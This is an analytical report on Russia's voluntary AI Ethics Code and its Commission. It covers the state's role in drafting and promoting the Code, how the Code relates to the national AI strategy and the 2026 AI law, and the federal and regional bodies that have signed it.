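# How the Russian state backs the national AI Ethics Code and its Commission

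## What are the Code and its Commission, and which government bodies helped create them?

Russia's AI Ethics Code is a voluntary document on how to make and use artificial intelligence for civilian purposes. Lawyers call such documents soft law, meaning published norms that guide conduct but cannot be enforced in court. The first signatories signed the Code in Moscow on 26 October 2021, at a forum that a deputy prime minister and a senior Kremlin official attended. An industry association, the AI Alliance, led the drafting. The Alliance's members at the time were the state-controlled bank Sberbank, the internet companies Yandex and VK, the telecoms operator MTS, the oil company Gazprom Neft and a state investment fund, the Russian Direct Investment Fund. The Alliance also runs the secretariat of the Commission, which admits new signatories and issues guidance on the Code.

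### What the text covers

The Russian original, *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, has two parts. Section 1 sets out the ethical principles under six headings. Under these principles, people's rights and interests come first, humans are responsible for whatever an AI system does, and developers should be truthful about what their products can do. One heading places the development of the technology above competition between companies. Section 2 deals with the Code's application and covers the laws and strategies behind it, the people it addresses, how to join, and who oversees it.

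Those who join agree to follow "recommendations", but Section I words some more strongly than others. AI actors "must" know and obey Russian law, and they must not let anyone use AI to harm people, property or the environment. Section I only recommends telling users that they are dealing with a machine, and only where human rights or critical areas of a person's life are at stake. The whole Code is voluntary, so even its strongest wording has no legal force of its own, though AI actors have to obey the law regardless.

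The Code does not cover military systems or anything that Russian legislation or technical regulation already governs, so its scope shrinks whenever legislators or ministries make a binding rule about AI. They have begun to do so with Russia's first federal law on AI, No. 243-FZ, adopted in the summer of 2026. According to *Объединения и институты развития, формирующие правила игры* (2026), an article in Vedomosti's partner section, the law defines "sovereign" and "national" models and leaves more than a dozen matters to later government acts. The article also credits the Commission with maintaining soft law that reacts to new developments faster than legislation can.

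The Code uses the term "AI actor" for anyone, including foreigners, who takes part in the life cycle of an AI system in Russia, or of one that affects people there. It lists developers, customers, data suppliers, testers, manufacturers, operators and people who take part in regulating AI, including those who write technical documents, requirements and standards. A civil servant drafting an AI standard is therefore an AI actor, whether or not their ministry has signed the Code.

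The English edition, AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code*, omits some of this. Its definition of AI actors has no territorial test. It refers to an "international school" of AI development and to private investors, where the Russian text has a "national school" and Russian private investors. It also replaces the Russian list of legal foundations, which includes the National AI Strategy, with a line about the national legislation of AI actors and international treaties. The English edition seems intended for foreign readers, and the Russian text is the better source on the state's role.

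### Two clauses that bring in the state

Clause 2.9 of Section I concerns what the Russian text calls "strong" AI and the English edition calls "general" AI. Its heading refers to controlling the recursive self-improvement of AI systems, in which a system uses each improvement to itself to make further ones, but the body of the clause doesn't discuss self-improvement. It encourages AI actors to cooperate in finding out how people might create "strong" AI and in preventing the threats it poses, and it ends by stating that the use of "strong" AI "should be under the control of the state".

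That is the Code's boldest claim for the state, but it has very little detail. The sentence covers use but not research, names no agency, and creates no licence or duty to report. It is also unclear what it would apply to. The business daily Kommersant (2021) reported that speakers at the signing forum took "strong" AI to mean a system with a will of its own, and guessed that it would arrive in anywhere from seven years to several decades. Yet that same October, a research centre called "Strong AI in Industry", at ITMO University in St Petersburg, received a grant of more than a billion roubles from the federal AI project. ITMO University explained the term as AI that matches the creative work of a professional such as a designer or an engineer. On that reading, clause 2.9 would cover much more, including work that the state was already funding.

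Under clause 1.5, AI actors should assess the risks of their own systems at every stage. For critical applications "in special cases", the Code welcomes an assessment by a neutral third party or an authorised official body, provided that it does not harm the system's performance or security and that it protects the developer's intellectual property and trade secrets. Again the Code does not name the official body, and a developer can choose the third party instead or decline both. Some of those involved in the drafting have overstated the clause. Ruslan Ibragimov, director of legal research at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, told the university that the Code "prescribes the need for an independent assessment" of risks, but the Code only welcomes one, and only in special cases.

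### How the Commission works

The Code has only a short clause on the Commission. The Commission considers applications from AI actors and keeps a public register of those who have joined. It may set up working groups that include people from business, science and state bodies. The AI Alliance provides the secretariat, "with the participation of other interested organizations".

The Commission's own regulations, AI Alliance Russia's *Положение о Комиссии по реализации Кодекса этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2023), describe it as a collegial body of a voluntary association of commercial, scientific and public organisations. It has an odd number of members, at least seven, with an equal balance between business on one side and science and public organisations on the other. Each signatory appoints an AI ethics officer, and these officers elect the members and the chair for two-year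 terms. Members must represent signatories, but outsiders can join as non-voting observers.

The Commission's strongest sanction against a signatory is to have it removed from the register. A signatory can be removed for breaking the Code or for failing to meet its requirements, once the Commission has confirmed that failure. In cases of breach, the Commission prepares a proposal for the Supervisory Council, a body meant to coordinate state authorities, business, developers, experts and religious denominations on ethical regulation and state AI policy. The Council is the only part of the structure where the regulations formally bring in state authorities to coordinate with industry. Its procedures are left to a separate document.

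Under point 1.4 of the regulations, the Commission also does not consider how executive, legislative or judicial bodies, oversight agencies or the Bank of Russia carry out the Code. The only body responsible for monitoring the Code therefore has no power to examine what the government does with it, even though people who regulate AI count as AI actors and the Alliance's web page on the Code lists the government first among those it addresses.

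### Who sits on it

The signatories' ethics officers elected the first Commission on 30 May 2022. AI Alliance Russia's *A Commission on AI Ethics has been established in Russia* (2022) names Andrey Neznamov of Sberbank as chair and nine other members, from Yandex, MTS, the Skolkovo Foundation, the Center for Strategic Research and five universities. None held a government post as their main job, but the membership page from that period, AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code*, lists one member, Yuri Lindre of the Skoltech university, as also being executive secretary of the AI committee in Russia's Commission for UNESCO.

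Neznamov kept the chair at the next election, in July 2024. The voting members named in AI Alliance Russia's *The new composition of the Commission* (2024) again came from companies, universities, the bar and industry associations. Sergey Astakhov of the Analytical Center, the expert body that serves the Russian cabinet, joined only as an observer. A later list on the Code's current website, AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code*, gives his post as deputy head of the Center's department for AI research centres and labels him "Supervisor". This is almost certainly a mistranslation of the Russian for "observer", since the 2024 announcement explicitly calls him an observer.

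So no serving minister, ministry official or member of parliament appears among the voting members on any of these lists, though some members are on public payrolls. Roman Reshetnikov works at a telemedicine centre that belongs to the Moscow city health department, and several others teach at state universities. They run research units and degree courses rather than make policy. Some officials do sit in the working groups, of which AI Alliance Russia lists seven. The group on AI in justice includes Igor Emshanov of the Blagoveshchensk City Court, in the Far East, and Astakhov belongs to the group that collects good practice. The regulations give the heads of working groups the status of Commission members, so an official might in principle join the Commission by heading a group, but the heads listed come from companies, universities, the bar and a non-profit centre.

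Sberbank's role is more striking than any official's, because it supplies both the Commission's chair and its executive secretary, Sofia Fokina, whose job title appears in AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Advisory Council*. That Council is a newer body that includes Commission members and Orthodox, Muslim and Jewish clergy. The Alliance runs the secretariat, and its first deputy head, Stanislav Kulbyatsky, now sits on the Commission too.

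### The drafting in 2021

Industry wrote the Code at the state's request. TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia* reports that President Vladimir Putin called for an internal moral and ethical code for AI in December 2020 and stressed that professionals and business should take part in writing it. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko, who became the Code's most visible backer in the cabinet, told the forum that the finished text fully met the president's request. According to Kommersant, the AI strategy and the federal AI project had already provided for the drafting of such a code.

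A draft was in circulation by September 2021. AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code discussed at the Federation Council* (2021) describes a round table on it held by the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament. Senator Irina Rukavishnikova, first deputy chair of the committee on constitutional legislation, welcomed the draft but said that a code did not settle the matter and that its principles should develop into legal norms and enforcement practice. Many in the Alliance probably did not want to hear this. Neznamov, speaking for Sberbank and the Alliance, also talked of bringing common approaches into the legal field, but "harmoniously". Further discussions took place at the Civic Chamber, a consultative body for civil society, and at Digital Economy, a non-profit where companies and officials discuss digital policy.

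Chernyshenko said that more than 500 experts took part in the consultation and that the drafters received and worked through more than 300 proposals, according to TASS's *Over 100 organizations will sign Code on AI ethics by end of 2021* (2021). These figures show that the consultation was wide, but they don't cover how many proposals changed the text or whether those proposals came from officials or companies.

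The signing forum, "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: The Beginning of Trust", took place at the offices of the state news agency TASS. Besides Chernyshenko, the guests included Sergey Kiriyenko, first deputy chief of staff of the Presidential Administration, and Tatyana Matveeva, who headed the president's directorate for information technology. The signatories used Gosklyuch, the state's mobile e-signature service, in what TASS reported was its first use for signing agreements. State corporations such as Rosatom signed on the same day as private companies. The register has since grown to 1,294 names.

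### Co-authors or supporters?

Accounts of the drafting agree that the Alliance led it. On what the Ministry of Economic Development and the Analytical Center did, they diverge.

| Account | State bodies it names | Their part in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alliance Russia, September 2021 | Analytical Center, Ministry | "support" |
| AI Alliance Russia, October 2021 | Presidential Administration, Analytical Center, Ministry | "support" |
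| TASS, October 2021 | Analytical Center, Ministry | joint authors |
| HSE University, on the signing | Analytical Center, Ministry | developed "together with" them |
| ITMO University, on the signing | Analytical Center, Ministry | "in collaboration with" them |
| Kommersant, November 2021 | Analytical Center | joint drafter |
| AI Alliance Russia, May 2022 | Ministry, Analytical Center | "support" |

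The Alliance, which presents the Code as self-regulation, consistently describes the two government bodies as supporters. The state news agency calls them authors, and the universities that signed the Code describe their role as something in between. Each side had a reason to choose its wording, so the labels alone can't establish who wrote what, and none of these accounts attributes any specific clause to either body.

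There is still some evidence that the Analytical Center helped draft the Code. Kommersant names the Center, but not the Ministry, as a drafter. The Center's deputy head, Sergey Nakvasin, spoke publicly about the Code when it came out, and the Center has since kept an observer on the Commission. There is no comparable evidence for the Ministry beyond its name in the credits. It is therefore defensible to call the Analytical Center a co-author, but safer to call the Ministry a supporter.

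### What became of the federal project

On the day of the signing, TASS also announced that the Code would "become part of" the federal AI project and Russia's strategy for the information society to 2030. A federal project is a state work programme with set tasks, so inclusion in one would have given the Code firmer standing than the signing alone.

There is little evidence that this happened. A month later, Kommersant described the reverse relationship, in which the federal project provided for the drafting of a code. A programme can complete that task without incorporating the text. Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025) report in *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* that the project's parent programme, Digital Economy, expired in December 2024 and became a national project called Data Economy, with the AI project extended. They do not mention the Code in describing this change. All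 three worked at Sberbank and one chairs the Commission, so they had good reason to mention the Code if it had gained a formal place there. Most likely, the federal project produced the Code but never made it a working part of the programme.

### Backing since then

Official approval of the Code continues. On 14 September 2026, Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko cited it in a lecture at the International Youth Festival, saying that responsibility for decisions made on an AI's recommendation must stay with a human. RT's *Чернышенко рассказал о российском Кодексе этики искусственного интеллекта* (2026) presents this as an excerpt, but it is closer to a paraphrase of clause 3.2, where the responsible "human" may also be a company or another legal entity. Chernyshenko plainly regards the Code as government-approved if he still cites it five years on, but citing it in a lecture doesn't oblige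 any ministry to do anything.

Chernyshenko's position has since grown stronger. On 26 November 2026, Kommersant's *Путин включил Чернышенко в комиссию по вопросам ИИ* (2026) reported that the deputy prime minister had been appointed co-chair of the presidential commission on the development of AI technologies. This commission is separate from the Code's Commission. Vedomosti describes the presidential commission's job as using administrative power to speed up the adoption of AI, a power the Code's Commission does not have.

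## What do Russia's AI strategy and regulatory policy say about ethics and the Code?

Russian state policy provided for ethical rules on AI two years before the AI Alliance produced the Code. Later policy documents still mention ethics, usually in a line or two of a long text about developing the technology. The Code openly draws on the two oldest policy documents. There is less evidence that later policy draws on the Code, and most of it is indirect.

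### The 2019 Strategy

President Putin approved the National AI Strategy by Decree 490 on 10 October 2019. It is a planning document that directs the state more than it directs industry. Paragraph 3 makes it the basis for government programmes and for the plans of state corporations and companies with state participation.

Paragraph 19 of the strategy lists seven principles whose observance is "obligatory during the implementation of this Strategy", according to *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), an English translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Three of the principles concern ethics. One protects human rights and liberties, including the right to work. The security principle rules out using AI to harm people or organisations intentionally. The transparency principle covers how intelligible a system's workings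 are and gives users access to information about its algorithms. The other four concern industrial policy: technological sovereignty, close links between research and the economy, thrifty use of existing state measures, and competition between Russian organisations.

The Strategy calls its principles "obligatory", and paragraph 52 includes "the entrepreneurial community" among those who carry out the Strategy. But the text sets no penalty for ignoring the principles and assigns nobody to check whether private companies observe them.

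The Strategy covers ethical rules separately, in the part on regulation. According to paragraph 48, Russia needs to adapt its legislation and formulate ethical standards "in order to stimulate the development and use" of AI, but excessive regulation might significantly slow the technology down. Paragraph 49 lists seven directions for regulatory work, the last of which is to formulate ethical rules for human interaction with AI. The Strategy gives no further detail on what the rules should contain or who should write them.

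Ethics entered Russian AI policy as a way to speed up adoption. Paragraph 8 suggests the reason, which is that people may doubt or reject results they can't understand, and this distrust may hold the technology back. A voluntary code suits that purpose because it can reassure the public without adding a legal duty that might slow adoption.

Paragraph 49 also includes a direction that is in tension with the later Code. It provides for legal conditions under which AI systems could take individual decisions, even in the work of public authorities. It makes exceptions for decisions that might infringe people's rights and for functions that protect public and national safety. Under clause 3.2 of the Code, AI actors should not hand "responsible moral choice" to an AI system. The two are compatible, since a system can make a routine decision while a person remains answerable for it, but the Code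 could discourage an official from automating a public service, which the Strategy encourages.

The Strategy also gave industry a formal role in policymaking. Paragraph 54 provided for an association of organisations that develop and introduce AI. The government was to work with this association on the action plan and on proposals for amending the Strategy every three years. The AI Alliance appears to have taken on this role.

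### The 2020 Concept

On 19 August 2020, a year before the Code existed, the government approved its Concept, a policy paper on regulating AI and robotics, by Instruction 2129-r. The paper favoured light regulation and gave ethics codes and industry self-regulation a place beside legislation. Neznamov and colleagues divide the regulation it shaped into statutory, ethical and technical parts.

The three branches have grown very unevenly. In the statutory branch, parliament passed laws on experimental legal regimes, which exempt named participants from specified rules so that they can test a technology. In the technical branch, the Ministry of Economic Development and the federal standards agency adopted a programme of 131 standards. The ethical branch has the Code and the Commission's guidance. Although Neznamov chairs the Commission, the three authors' survey gives the Code only one short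 paragraph near the end, well after driverless lorries and medical software.

Certification shows the same imbalance. Clause 2.8 of the Code allows AI actors to set up voluntary certification of their systems against Russian legal standards and the Code. The standards agency has since registered Intellimetrics, a voluntary certification system for AI. Neznamov and colleagues write that it tests algorithms against national technical standards, and do not mention the Code among its criteria.

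Official publicity gives the Code a larger role. update-aigovru.delion.ru's *Regulatory*, a copy of a page from Russia's national AI portal, presents the Code alongside laws, presidential instructions and technical standards. The page includes a warning that a lack of proper regulation can lead to misinformation, discrimination and damage to democratic processes, and it presents the Code, which nobody has to sign, as the means of avoiding all this.

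The 2020 Concept expired on 31 December 2024. By then, according to Neznamov and colleagues, more than half of its provisions had been carried out.

### What the Code takes from both documents

The Code's legal foundations are listed as the constitution, Russian legislation and three strategic planning documents: the National AI Strategy, the National Security Strategy and the 2020 Concept. The list also appears in an early English translation, a-ai.ru's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2021). The Code "takes into account" everything on the list, a loose phrase that aligns it with state policy without making it a legal act under the Strategy or the Concept. The Concept has since lapsed.

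The next clause, which has more practical effect, gives terms in the Code the definitions used in legislation, strategic planning documents and technical regulation. This helps with clause 2.9, on state control of "strong" AI, because the Code doesn't define that term. Paragraph 9 of the 2019 Strategy describes strong AI as a system that can, like a person, solve various problems, think, interact and adapt to changing conditions. This is more demanding than ITMO University's explanation of the term, which was AI that matches the creative work of one profession, but it doesn't require a machine to have a will of its own.

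It also means the president can change the meaning of clause 2.9 without consulting the Commission. DataGuidance's *Russia*, a regulatory news item, lists "strong artificial intelligence" among the terms that the 2024 decree newly defined.

The Code and the Strategy are harder to reconcile on competition. The Strategy's seventh principle rules out restricting competition between Russian organisations working on AI, whereas the Code's fifth heading ranks competition below the development of AI. The clauses under that heading are milder, covering honest comparisons between products, shared warnings about critical vulnerabilities, and cooperation on data and tools. Still, the large companies of the AI Alliance chose the heading, and smaller rivals could fairly question its purpose.

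### The 2024 revision

On 15 February 2024 Putin signed Decree 124, which amended the Strategy at length. TASS put the changes at about 40 pages and quoted a new passage that blames "unfriendly countries" and their restrictions for some of the challenges facing Russian AI. Neznamov and colleagues count 28 areas of regulation in the revised text, against nine in the original. (Paragraph 49 of the original lists seven, so they must have counted some from elsewhere.)

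Neznamov and colleagues mention ethics twice in their summary of the new measures. Under regulation, the revised Strategy provides for "improving the rules of AI ethics", and under international cooperation, for promoting Russian technologies and ethical standards abroad. The 2019 text referred to formulating ethical rules. The change to "improving" implies that Russia had such rules by 2024, most likely the Code, though this is an inference from general wording. Neznamov and colleagues discuss the Code separately and do not say whether the revised Strategy names it.

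Mentioning the Code by name would have little legal effect. A mention in a review of results would record that the Code exists, while one in a list of tasks could direct ministries to promote or develop it. Neither would oblige a private developer to follow it.

The Strategy's principles are better evidence of a connection to the Code. Paragraph 51.10 of the revised Strategy includes humanism, human autonomy and non-discrimination, and the Code has a clause on each.

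Humanism is the broadest of the three. Clause 1.1 of the Code treats individual rights and freedoms as the greatest value and the central test of ethical conduct. It also covers preserving moral, spiritual and cultural values and national traditions. The 2019 Strategy already protected human rights, so the revision mostly renamed the principle and broadened it.

None of the seven principles of 2019 dealt with autonomy. Under clause 1.2 of the Code, however, AI actors should preserve people's ability to make their own decisions and assess in advance whether a system could damage human cognitive abilities.

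The 2019 Strategy used the word "nondiscriminatory" only about users' access to information on algorithms. Clause 1.4 of the Code applies the idea to the algorithms and datasets themselves, with two sizeable limits. AI actors should check that their systems do not "intentionally" discriminate, but much of the discrimination that worries critics of AI arises unintentionally from skewed data. The clause also exempts rules for treating groups of users differently if an AI actor openly declares them.

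Some of the shared vocabulary probably came from the AI Alliance, which led the drafting of the Code and also helped revise the Strategy. The portal page lists a presidential instruction for the Presidential Administration to prepare the decree amending the Strategy together with the government and the Alliance. International texts such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics may have supplied some of the rest. The overlap therefore does not by itself show that the state examined the Code's principles and adopted them.

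According to Neznamov and colleagues, the revision also includes binding requirements to introduce AI as a condition of receiving subsidies. They report no similar condition for ethics, so under the Strategy as they describe it, a company could lose public money for failing to use AI but not for ignoring the Code.

### Will law push ethics aside?

Petrochenkov's 2024 analysis treats the Strategy and the Code as complementary, and criticises the revised Strategy for repeating its principles inconsistently. It also predicts that ethics will become less prominent as binding law is introduced.

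The first two points are fair. The Strategy sets goals for the state, while the Code addresses the people who build and use AI systems, so each covers what the other leaves out. The complaint about repetition is also partly fair, since human rights in paragraph 19 and humanism in paragraph 51.10 largely overlap.

Russian lawyers disagree about whether the predicted move from ethical principles to law would be a good thing. Before anyone had signed the Code, Senator Rukavishnikova already wanted its principles to develop into legal norms. Yulia Kharitonova, a law professor at Moscow State University, thinks it is too early to write principles for AI into legislation while the technology is developing so quickly. Three developments since 2024 test the prediction.

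### The 2025 draft concept

In August 2025, www1.ru (2025) reported that the Ministry of Digital Development and the AI Alliance had jointly prepared a draft concept for regulating AI to 2030. Neznamov and colleagues say the Alliance prepared a draft to replace the 2020 Concept, and list the ministry among the places where it was discussed. As with the Code, the accounts differ on how much of the work the ministry and the Alliance each did. The draft was still in expert discussion that August and had yet to go to other ministries for approval, so Russia had no regulatory concept for AI in force for at least the first seven months of the year.

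The draft sets out principles but proposes no specific legislation. Most of the principles that www1.ru lists are similar to those in the Code.

| Subject | 2019 Strategy | Code, 2021 | Draft concept, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People first | Protection of rights and liberties | Human-centred and humanistic approach | Human-centred approach |
| Autonomy | No principle | Respect for human autonomy and freedom of will | Respect for autonomy and freedom of will |
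| Harm | No intentional harm | No harm to life, health, property or the environment | Ban on causing harm |
| Trust | Low trust described as an obstacle | Activities to raise public trust | Trust in technology |
| Sovereignty | A principle of its own | Support for a "national school" of AI | A principle of its own |

The draft's wording on autonomy is almost identical to the heading of clause 1.2. The draft also has a principle against "anthropomorphization", which has no direct counterpart in the Code. Clause 2.5, on telling users they are dealing with a machine, comes closest.

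This counts against the simple form of the prediction, because ethical language was still spreading through official policy in 2025. That spread may do little to strengthen the Code itself, because once a government paper includes the Code's principles, officials can cite that paper instead.

### The presidential commission

The second development, by contrast, was a decree whose stated purpose does not mention ethics. On 26 February 2026 Putin created the presidential commission on AI that Chernyshenko now co-chairs. Its tasks include coordinating federal and regional authorities, the Bank of Russia and other organisations, according to TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development*. The decree's stated purpose, quoted in Business Magazine's *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (2026), is to develop AI and introduce it into the economy,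 social services and public administration.

Putin's meeting with officials and IT companies that April had the same emphasis. Its main topic was speeding up the introduction of AI and building a stable technological base in Russia, according to Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026). Neither source shows that the president has dropped ethics.

### The first federal law

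The third development is the arrival of binding law, which is also the most direct test. Earlier proposals had not become law. Neznamov and colleagues list a 2016 robotics bill from the technology investor Dmitry Grishin and a 2017 model convention, both meant mainly to start a discussion. In February 2025, public discussion opened on a more ambitious draft, "On Regulating AI Systems in Russia", which would have created a comprehensive framework.

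In June 2026 RT's *В России подготовили новую версию законопроекта об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reported that a new version of the government's AI bill had shifted from strictly regulating the industry to stimulating it. The government submitted the bill to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, on 25 June. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko, who oversaw the drafting, called it a starting point for a legal framework in Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Правительство внесло в Госдуму законопроект о поддержке нейросетей* (2026). He said its main tasks were to put a basic definition of AI into Russian law and to give priority to domestic technology.

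The Duma approved the AI regulation bill at first reading on 7 July, as Prime's *Госдума одобрила проект о регулировании ИИ в России* (2026) reported, and finished voting on it two days later. It is now Law No. 243-FZ. Izvestia's *Госдума приняла закон о регулировании ИИ-технологий* (2026) gave September 2026 as the expected start date, with some provisions following on 1 March 2027.

The fullest account of the bill's contents, the Moskva news agency's *Госдума одобрила законопроект о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026), describes a narrower law than Izvestia's summary, which states that the law sets "norms of ethics" and so suggests that ethics would become binding. At first reading, the bill contained general principles for regulating large foundation models, meaning general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It made the Ministry of Digital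 Development the responsible authority. It also provided for state support of "sovereign" and "national" models, to secure technological independence and preserve "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

Those values have a precedent in clause 1.1 of the Code, which includes moral and spiritual values and national traditions alongside cultural and linguistic diversity. In the Code they guide how developers should behave, whereas the bill treats them as a reason for the state to back domestic models. The agency's account does not mention the Code or any other code of ethics.

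Petrochenkov's prediction has therefore only partly come true. Legislation takes precedence over the Code, so the new law replaces it wherever both cover the same question about a large foundation model. If the final text kept the billion-parameter threshold, the law does not cover smaller systems, including many that score borrowers or sort job applications. The Code still applies to these systems, except where other laws already do.

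## Which federal agencies and regions have signed, and what does signing commit them to?

By March 2025, 44 federal bodies, 52 regional and city bodies and one court had joined the Code. The federal bodies include 13 of Russia's 21 ministries. The AI Alliance (2025) lists all these signatories in a separate register from companies, universities and other institutions. Signing gave them few obligations, and the Commission does not check whether they comply.

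### Federal ministries and agencies

Only three federal bodies had joined the Code in its first two years, according to the Alliance's list of November 2023: the industrial safety regulator Rostekhnadzor, the transport regulator Rostransnadzor, and Rossotrudnichestvo, which handles cultural ties abroad. By March 2024, the AI Alliance (2024) listed 41 federal bodies in its English register.

| Date of list | Federal bodies | Regional and city bodies | Courts |
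|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 3 | 14 | 0 |
| March 2024 | 41 | 16 | 0 |
| March 2025 | 44 | 52 | 1 |

These counts leave out one duplicate regional entry in each of the first two lists. The March 2024 figure should probably be 42, because Rostekhnadzor is missing from that list but appears on the ones before and after it.

The agencies that joined that winter included the Foreign Ministry and the ministries of transport, energy, labour, agriculture, culture, and industry and trade. The Treasury, the Federal Tax Service, the Customs Service and the antimonopoly service also joined. The Ministry of Economic Development joined more than two years after it had supported the drafting.

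Somebody in government probably coordinated the signings, since thirty-nine federal bodies are unlikely to have decided separately to sign within four months. The events page on the Code's website has no headline about these signings, although it announces ceremonies for as few as four new members. Putin signed the revised AI strategy in the same period, which may have prompted them, but there is no direct evidence of a link.

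Eight ministries were still missing from the register in March 2025: Defence, Interior, Justice, Finance, Health, Education, Science and Higher Education, and Digital Development. The Defence Ministry's absence is easy to understand, since the Code covers only civilian AI. The absence of the Ministry of Digital Development is more surprising, because the government's 2026 AI bill made it the responsible authority for large models. Some agencies have signed even though the ministry above them has not, including the Tax Service, which is under the Finance Ministry, and the health regulator Roszdravnadzor, which is under the Health Ministry.

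The Alliance's 2025 English register also lists the "Office of the President". In the Russian register, this is the directorate that manages the president's property and services, a less senior body than the English name suggests. The Presidential Administration, whose officials have attended signings since 2021, is not listed.

### Regions and the one court

Sakhalin, a thinly populated island region in the Far East, accounts for 33 of the 52 regional and city entries. Its digital ministry had signed by March 2024. Nearly all of the region's other executive bodies followed over the next year, including the agency for livestock breeding and the inspectorate for tractors and other self-propelled machines.

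Authorities from only 18 of Russia's more than 80 regions have signed. In most of them the signatory is the ministry or department for digital development. Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, is the only region whose government signed as a whole. In Nizhny Novgorod the city administration signed, while the governments of Moscow, St Petersburg and Tatarstan have not signed.

The AI Alliance's *AEF 2024* (2024) reports that in the Amur region, on the Chinese border, for example, nine participants signed the code at an economic forum in Blagoveshchensk in May 2024, and that the regional digital minister, Denis Zemnukhov, took part. Judging by the later lists, the nine were probably the region's digital and justice ministries, the Amur Regional Court, four universities and academies, a soya research institute and a company called InfoCom. The Regional Court is still the only court on the register.

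The region has since had some part in the Commission's work through Igor Emshanov of the Blagoveshchensk City Court, a member of the working group on AI in justice. But the court has not signed the Code, and the group writes guidance for the whole country, so his membership is no evidence that the Amur ministries have changed how they use AI.

### State institutions and state-owned companies

Many more signatories are state institutions with no governing role. Of the 325 entries on the AI Alliance's November 2024 list of companies and institutions, 48 are state universities and academies or parts of them. Some, such as the Higher School of Economics, joined early, while others joined in groups. The Alliance's *New entrants join the AI Code of Ethics* (2024) records a ceremony on 31 May 2024 for seven participants, including the Financial University and the Presidential Academy, which trains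 civil servants.

The list also includes federal hospitals, the Russian State Library, and a puppet theatre and a planetarium in Volgograd. The Analytical Center, which helped draft the Code, is listed as an autonomous non-profit organisation.

The state-owned companies that have signed include Sberbank, VTB, Gazprom, Russian Railways, the pipeline operator Transneft and the grid company Rosseti. The state corporation Rosatom has also signed. They all signed as businesses, and their signatures do not commit the ministries that oversee them.

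### How the total reached 1,294

The number of signatories grew slowly at first. Alexander Vedyakhin of Sberbank put it at more than 200 in September 2023, according to the AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2023). The next month, S. A. Zakharova, an official of the president's directorate for information technology, put it at more than 250, including 19 foreign organisations. The total passed 360 by April 2024 and, by the Alliance's count, 400 by July.

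The number of signatories roughly doubled on 18 September 2024. The AI Alliance's *TechCongress hosts mass signing of AI code of ethics* (2024) reports that 423 organisations joined at the International Technological Congress, bringing the total to 820. These totals are approximate, because they imply 397 earlier signatories, slightly fewer than the Alliance had already announced.

Only ten of the 423 signed separately, including the software firm PIX Robotics. The rest appear to have joined through two associations, RUSSOFT, which represents software companies, and ALRII, which represents AI laboratories. The associations' members became "associate" signatories, a status the Alliance introduced at this event. An associate declares that it adheres to the Code but takes no part in the Commission's work or the system of ethics officers.

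The Alliance names no public body among the 423 newcomers, who probably included none. Senator Irina Rukavishnikova, who attended, described the newcomers as domestic IT companies.

Officials publicised the event. Tatyana Matveeva of the Presidential Administration also attended, and the government's National Center for AI announced the result, as DataGuidance reported. The AI Alliance's *AI Journey* (2023) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko had attended an earlier signing by 11 organisations the previous November. But the associations' membership rolls are enough to explain the number 423, and there is no sign that a ministry recruited the companies.

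Signing rounds soon returned to their usual size. Three weeks later 16 organisations joined, half of them foreign, according to the AI Alliance's *New participants join AI Code of Ethics at AI Ethics Forum* (2024). The Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* put the total number of signatories at more than 900 by 2025. The AI Alliance's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* reports that 33 organisations from 22 countries joined at the Global Digital Forum that June. Another 73, including three associations, joined in September.

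By April 2026 the Code's website gave a total of 1,294 signatories, but the Alliance's published lists name about half that many. The October 2025 list of companies and institutions has 453 entries, including a few duplicates, and most of the additions since 2024 are small IT firms. The June 2025 list of foreign signatories has 84. Adding the 97 public bodies makes 634. The difference from the website's total is probably mostly the associate members who joined in September 2024, with later entrants making up the rest. Public bodies are about 15 per cent of the named signatories but only 7 or 8 per cent of the website's total.

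### What a signatory undertakes

A full signatory agrees to follow the Code's recommendations and appoints an AI ethics officer, who is responsible for carrying out the Code and acts as the contact person. The Code encourages signatories to appoint the officer when they join, or otherwise within two months, but sets no penalty for missing that deadline. A signatory may also set up an internal ethics commission for difficult cases. The same terms apply to ministries and software companies.

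Under the draft model rules of October 2023, an ethics officer advises and trains staff, monitors AI systems from design to operation, runs a channel for reporting breaches, and answers requests from the Commission. The officer reports at least once a year to the organisation's own management, which can end the appointment early. Signatories may adapt all of these rules.

The rules give the officer some independence. An officer may inform the Commission of a likely breach, and an explanatory note recommends that employment contracts protect officers from disciplinary action for doing so. Another note says that the officer should act if the organisation knowingly breaks the Code, but it refers the reader to clause 4.1.7, which is not in the draft.

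Under this model, a ministry's officer would be an official who reports to the ministry's leadership and has no right to request information covered by state secrecy. This would make it hard for the officer to challenge an AI project the minister favours. The officer could still be useful as someone for staff to consult before they buy or build a system.

It is unclear how many public bodies have appointed an ethics officer. Pankova (2023), in *Conference Results on "National Experience in Implementing the UNESCO Recommendation"*, reports S. A. Zakharova's October 2023 statement that every signatory had one, but most federal agencies had not yet signed. The Global Digital Forum repeats the claim for 2025, when it cannot have been true of the associate members. The register of public bodies names no officers.

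### The Foreign Ministry before and after signing

The Foreign Ministry has been the most visible federal signatory. Before signing, it helped organise the conference in Moscow on 27 October 2023 at which S. A. Zakharova spoke. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov sent a greeting that called for a common regulatory environment for new technologies. T. E. Dovgalenko, executive secretary of Russia's Commission for UNESCO, told the conference that Russia had begun to implement UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics through the Code even before UNESCO adopted it.

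The Foreign Ministry had signed the Code by March 2024. Its spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, later spoke at an AI ethics forum on 9 October, apparently the Alliance's 2024 forum. TASS's *Russia working to prevent AI from sparking aggressive competition globally* reports her complaint that Western-style competition now aims to eliminate rivals.

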